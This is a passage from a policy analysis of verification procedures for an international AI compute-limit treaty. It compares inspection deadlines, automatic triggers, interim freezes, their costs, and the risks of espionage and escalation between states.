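10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The run therefore passes the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, before the clarification is due. The table gives the times for other clusters and limits.

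| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

MIRI's own figures for reaching 10²⁴ FLOP are shorter, at 1.2 days with 10,000 chips and two years with 16. MIRI assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast on an H100.

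The next table compares the procedures, assuming the accuser acts on the day the run begins. The times for the chemical convention are the longest it allows for an undeclared site, and they exclude the inspectors' journey to the country.

| Procedure | Inspectors enter on day | FLOP performed by then |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, no clarification, Council agrees at once | 1 | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Chemical convention, no clarification | 5 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
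| MIRI's draft, clarification first, Council agrees at once | 6 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Chemical convention, clarification first | 15 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI's draft, clarification first, Council takes 30 days | 36 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Only an immediate inspection under the draft gets inspectors in before the run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, and a guilty Council member would be unlikely to agree to one. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, every procedure would be fast enough except the one in which the Council is slow. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would get in soon enough even after a delay of eight months, which is how long Iran kept them waiting for access to one site.

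Negotiators should therefore set the limit and the deadlines together. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a total that 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach.

A higher limit gives inspectors more time, but it may also permit a dangerous model, especially as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If negotiators lowered a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP at that rate, then after two years 10,000 chips would reach it in about three days instead of 29.

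Suspicion will probably arise before a training run starts or after it is under way. An accuser that notices the building during construction may have months to act, but one that learns of the cluster from a leaked model is too late to prevent the training. Inspectors who arrive after the training could still prove a breach, because the draft forbids any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, whatever it has been used for.

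None of these deadlines matters for 16 chips working alone. But an evader might connect many such groups, a possibility Rahman (2026) examines in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Ten thousand chips would make 625 groups of 16. If each site counted as a separate inspection, the yearly quota of 20 would cover about 3% of them. The quota should therefore count a suspected network as one case. Inspectors would also need to find the sites, and Rahman's recommended countermeasures, such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting, could help.

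### Triggers that need no accuser

An inspection could also start automatically when monitoring data show something unusual. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose this in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* because governments are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful patron. Their work came out of a research event in April 2026 that used an arms-control database at Uppsala University.

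The proposal calls for a new international inspectorate with a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as measurements that operators volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and would also respond to anomalies and government requests. An anomaly in computing activity could trigger a challenge inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

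The database covers 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that in treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. International bodies were responsible for 21% of all mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 that involved challenges. This suggests that negotiators prefer a neutral inspector when a visit implies an accusation. But 13 is a small number, and a treaty provision does not show that anyone used it.

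*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. START I scored 59, the INF Treaty 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The researchers attribute the high scores mainly to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to make demands of each other. They conclude that verification works best when it prioritises deep access and inspections that a host cannot easily delay or reject. However, they chose the score's weights themselves, and the score does not measure whether a treaty caught anyone cheating.

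Wan and colleagues also think deep access will be harder to justify for AI than reporting rules and triggers. They may be right about the politics, but a trigger without access would leave many cases unresolved, because outsiders can rarely tell what the chips are computing from an unusual electricity load.

#### How a trigger would handle the worked case

If a trigger detected the 10,000-chip run after a day and the host opened the site a day later, inspectors would arrive when the run had reached about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, still below the draft's limit. But the monitoring network would depend on data from the host country. A government running a secret cluster could falsify its electricity records or use its own generators, and it would not volunteer measurements. Automatic triggers would probably work better against an undeclared run on a declared cluster, or against a company deceiving its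 government.

False alarms could also use up the inspection quota. In the earlier example, monthly checks of 200 clusters with a 1% false-alarm rate produced 24 false alarms a year. If all the clusters were in one country, the false alarms alone would exceed the draft's quota of 20.

Requiring two unrelated signs, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would cut this to about one false alarm every four years. If each sign detected 90% of violations, requiring both would detect 81%. A sensible rule might be to ask a question after one sign and inspect after two. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work.

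A trigger also removes only the need for an accuser, and the host could still refuse to open its gates.

#### Inspectors who are already there

Another way to save time is to station people inside AI companies before any suspicion arises. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that human auditors monitor entire laboratories, using records that companies already keep. It reports that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save experiment logs. These auditors might notice an undeclared run within hours, but they would not see a secret cluster with a separate staff.

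Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would instead concentrate chips at audited sites and track 98.5% of them, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier chips, so the untracked 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, enough for 30 clusters like the one in the worked case. The plan needs verification technology that would take one or two years to develop.

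### Parallel steps, default approval and interim freezes

The simplest way to speed up the draft's procedure is to send the question and the inspection request together. Inspectors could travel while the suspect prepared its answer. If the Council agreed at once, inspectors would enter on day 1 instead of day 6. But innocent owners would lose the chance to clear themselves by letter. Inspectors could wait outside and leave if the answer was convincing, though the suspect's chips might keep running in the meantime.

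Default approval would remove the suspect's veto. An inspection would go ahead unless the Council stopped it within 12 hours, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If stopping it required consensus, a two-member Council could not overrule an accuser that was itself a member. The host would then have 24 hours to open the site, so inspectors would enter within 36 hours.

An interim freeze would stop the suspected cluster from computing until inspectors resolved the case. The table shows how much computation each measure would allow if the run began when the accuser acted and stopped when inspectors entered or the freeze took effect.

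| Measure | Time until the run stops | FLOP on 10,000 chips | FLOP on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification first, Council agrees at once | 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Default approval | 36 hours | 5.1 × 10²³ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Parallel steps, Council agrees at once | 24 hours | 3.4 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Freeze within 6 hours | 6 hours | 8.5 × 10²² | 8.5 × 10²³ |

Only the freeze keeps the larger cluster below 10²⁴ FLOP, and only if the operator obeys it.

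MIRI's draft agreement contains parts of such a rule. The technical body can pause an approved training run that shows worrying capabilities. If the body cannot verify what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must continually check that they stay off. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

The draft lets the Director-General make urgent changes to its thresholds immediately, but they need the Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. A similar power over suspected clusters would let a freeze begin before the suspect could block it. The freeze should probably expire much sooner than 30 days unless inspectors had found something or the host had refused to admit them.

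#### Checking that a cluster is frozen

Inspectors could read the electricity meter at a declared cluster, but the government may deny that a suspected secret site has any chips to switch off. The agreement could then limit the whole building's electricity use, for example to half a megawatt, a twentieth of what 10,000 H100s draw. If the site held that many, the limit would stop nearly all of them without the government having to admit what was inside.

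A real factory could not operate under that limit, so the owner should be able to choose an immediate inspection instead. Most factory owners would have little reason to refuse one. If a government left an expensive building idle rather than allow an inspection, that would not prove its guilt, since it might be protecting a military secret, but it would stop any training there.

A partial freeze would disrupt customers less. For instance, the operator might slow the connections between chips so that the chips could still serve users but not train a large model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* predicts that such limits would have hardly any effect without much better verification, including frequently wiping the chips' memory and re-running their work very accurately. Until those methods are ready, a complete shutdown would be easier to check.

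Switching off chips also erases their working memory, so a freeze could destroy evidence. The operator should therefore save the state of each job and seal the logs first. A violator might use the time this takes to delete files, but it could also do that without a freeze.

### Lessons from nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control, states check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. MIRI's draft combines the two. An international body would monitor declared clusters, and the United States and China would separately check each other.

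Panda and McKeon first advise against planning around the worst case. One definition in MIRI's draft does the opposite by assuming that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A university that miscounted and exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by 10% would fall under this definition. The Protective Actions still have to be necessary and proportionate, but a rule that presumed an ordinary breach and required evidence of anything worse would be safer.

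They also stress that definitions and mechanics are tedious but critical. The draft defines a training run and a cluster in detail, but not the "credible information" that justifies an inspection. A rule on freezes would have to specify when the time limit starts, who confirms the shutdown and who may restart the chips.

Their advice to prepare the technical work before there is a political opening seems especially useful here. Engineers could rehearse a freeze on a rented cluster, measure how long it takes to save the evidence, and test whether outside observers can tell that the chips have stopped. The exchanges between verification experts that Panda and McKeon propose might be a suitable setting for this.

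They expect the main obstacles to be political, as with nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries' AI dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than become an arms-control negotiation. They would focus it on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, so even a joint rehearsal might go further than they want.

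### False alarms, cost, espionage and escalation

Freezes would make false alarms more expensive. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, freezing 10,000 H100s costs $480,000 a day. If five of every six suspects are innocent and each freeze lasts six days, the innocent owners lose $14.4 million for each violator that the procedure stops. The parties could compensate them from a common fund. Money would be less help to a hospital that relied on the cluster, so essential services would need a backup elsewhere.

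A rival could also abuse the procedure. If it triggered 20 freezes of the same 100,000-chip cluster in a year, each lasting six days, the cluster would be idle for 120 days at a cost of $576 million. The agreement should therefore require new evidence before anyone can freeze the same cluster again, and make an accuser pay if it acted in bad faith.

The inspectorate would be expensive because inspections need many people. Ansari considers inspections deployable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at $3 million each, 100 inspectors would cost $300 million a year, about the price of the chips in a single 10,000-chip cluster at MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 chips. Recruitment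 might be harder than funding, because the inspectors would have to be qualified people who did not hope to return to the companies they inspected.

The draft offers limited protection against espionage. Inspectors, whom both sides approve, may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. However, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives. A European company might reasonably worry that its declarations would reach the governments of its largest competitors. Resident auditors with access to keystrokes would learn even more.

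Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's verification, which its designers call "trustless", would still require governments to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence, the bodies that settle disputes and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. This applies to every design here. A freeze reduces the problem somewhat, because inspectors can confirm that chips are off without learning what they were computing, but they would still need the records to find out whether a violation had already happened.

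Escalation is the most serious danger. Under MIRI's draft, if the suspect vetoes the accuser's request, the accuser could conclude that force is the only effective response left. Any government would find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate after an attack on its territory, and both initial Council members have nuclear weapons. The strikes on Iran also show that inspectors can lose existing access because of an attack.

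Default approval would give the accuser a lawful way to investigate before it considered an attack. If the suspect still refused, the parties could use the draft's controls on chip sales. These normally presume that the technical body will approve a sale between members. The agreement could reverse that presumption for any state that kept inspectors out. This would put less pressure on a country that makes its own chips, and it would not stop a training run already under way. But the other parties could resume deliveries if the suspect turned out to be innocent, whereas they could not undo an air strike.
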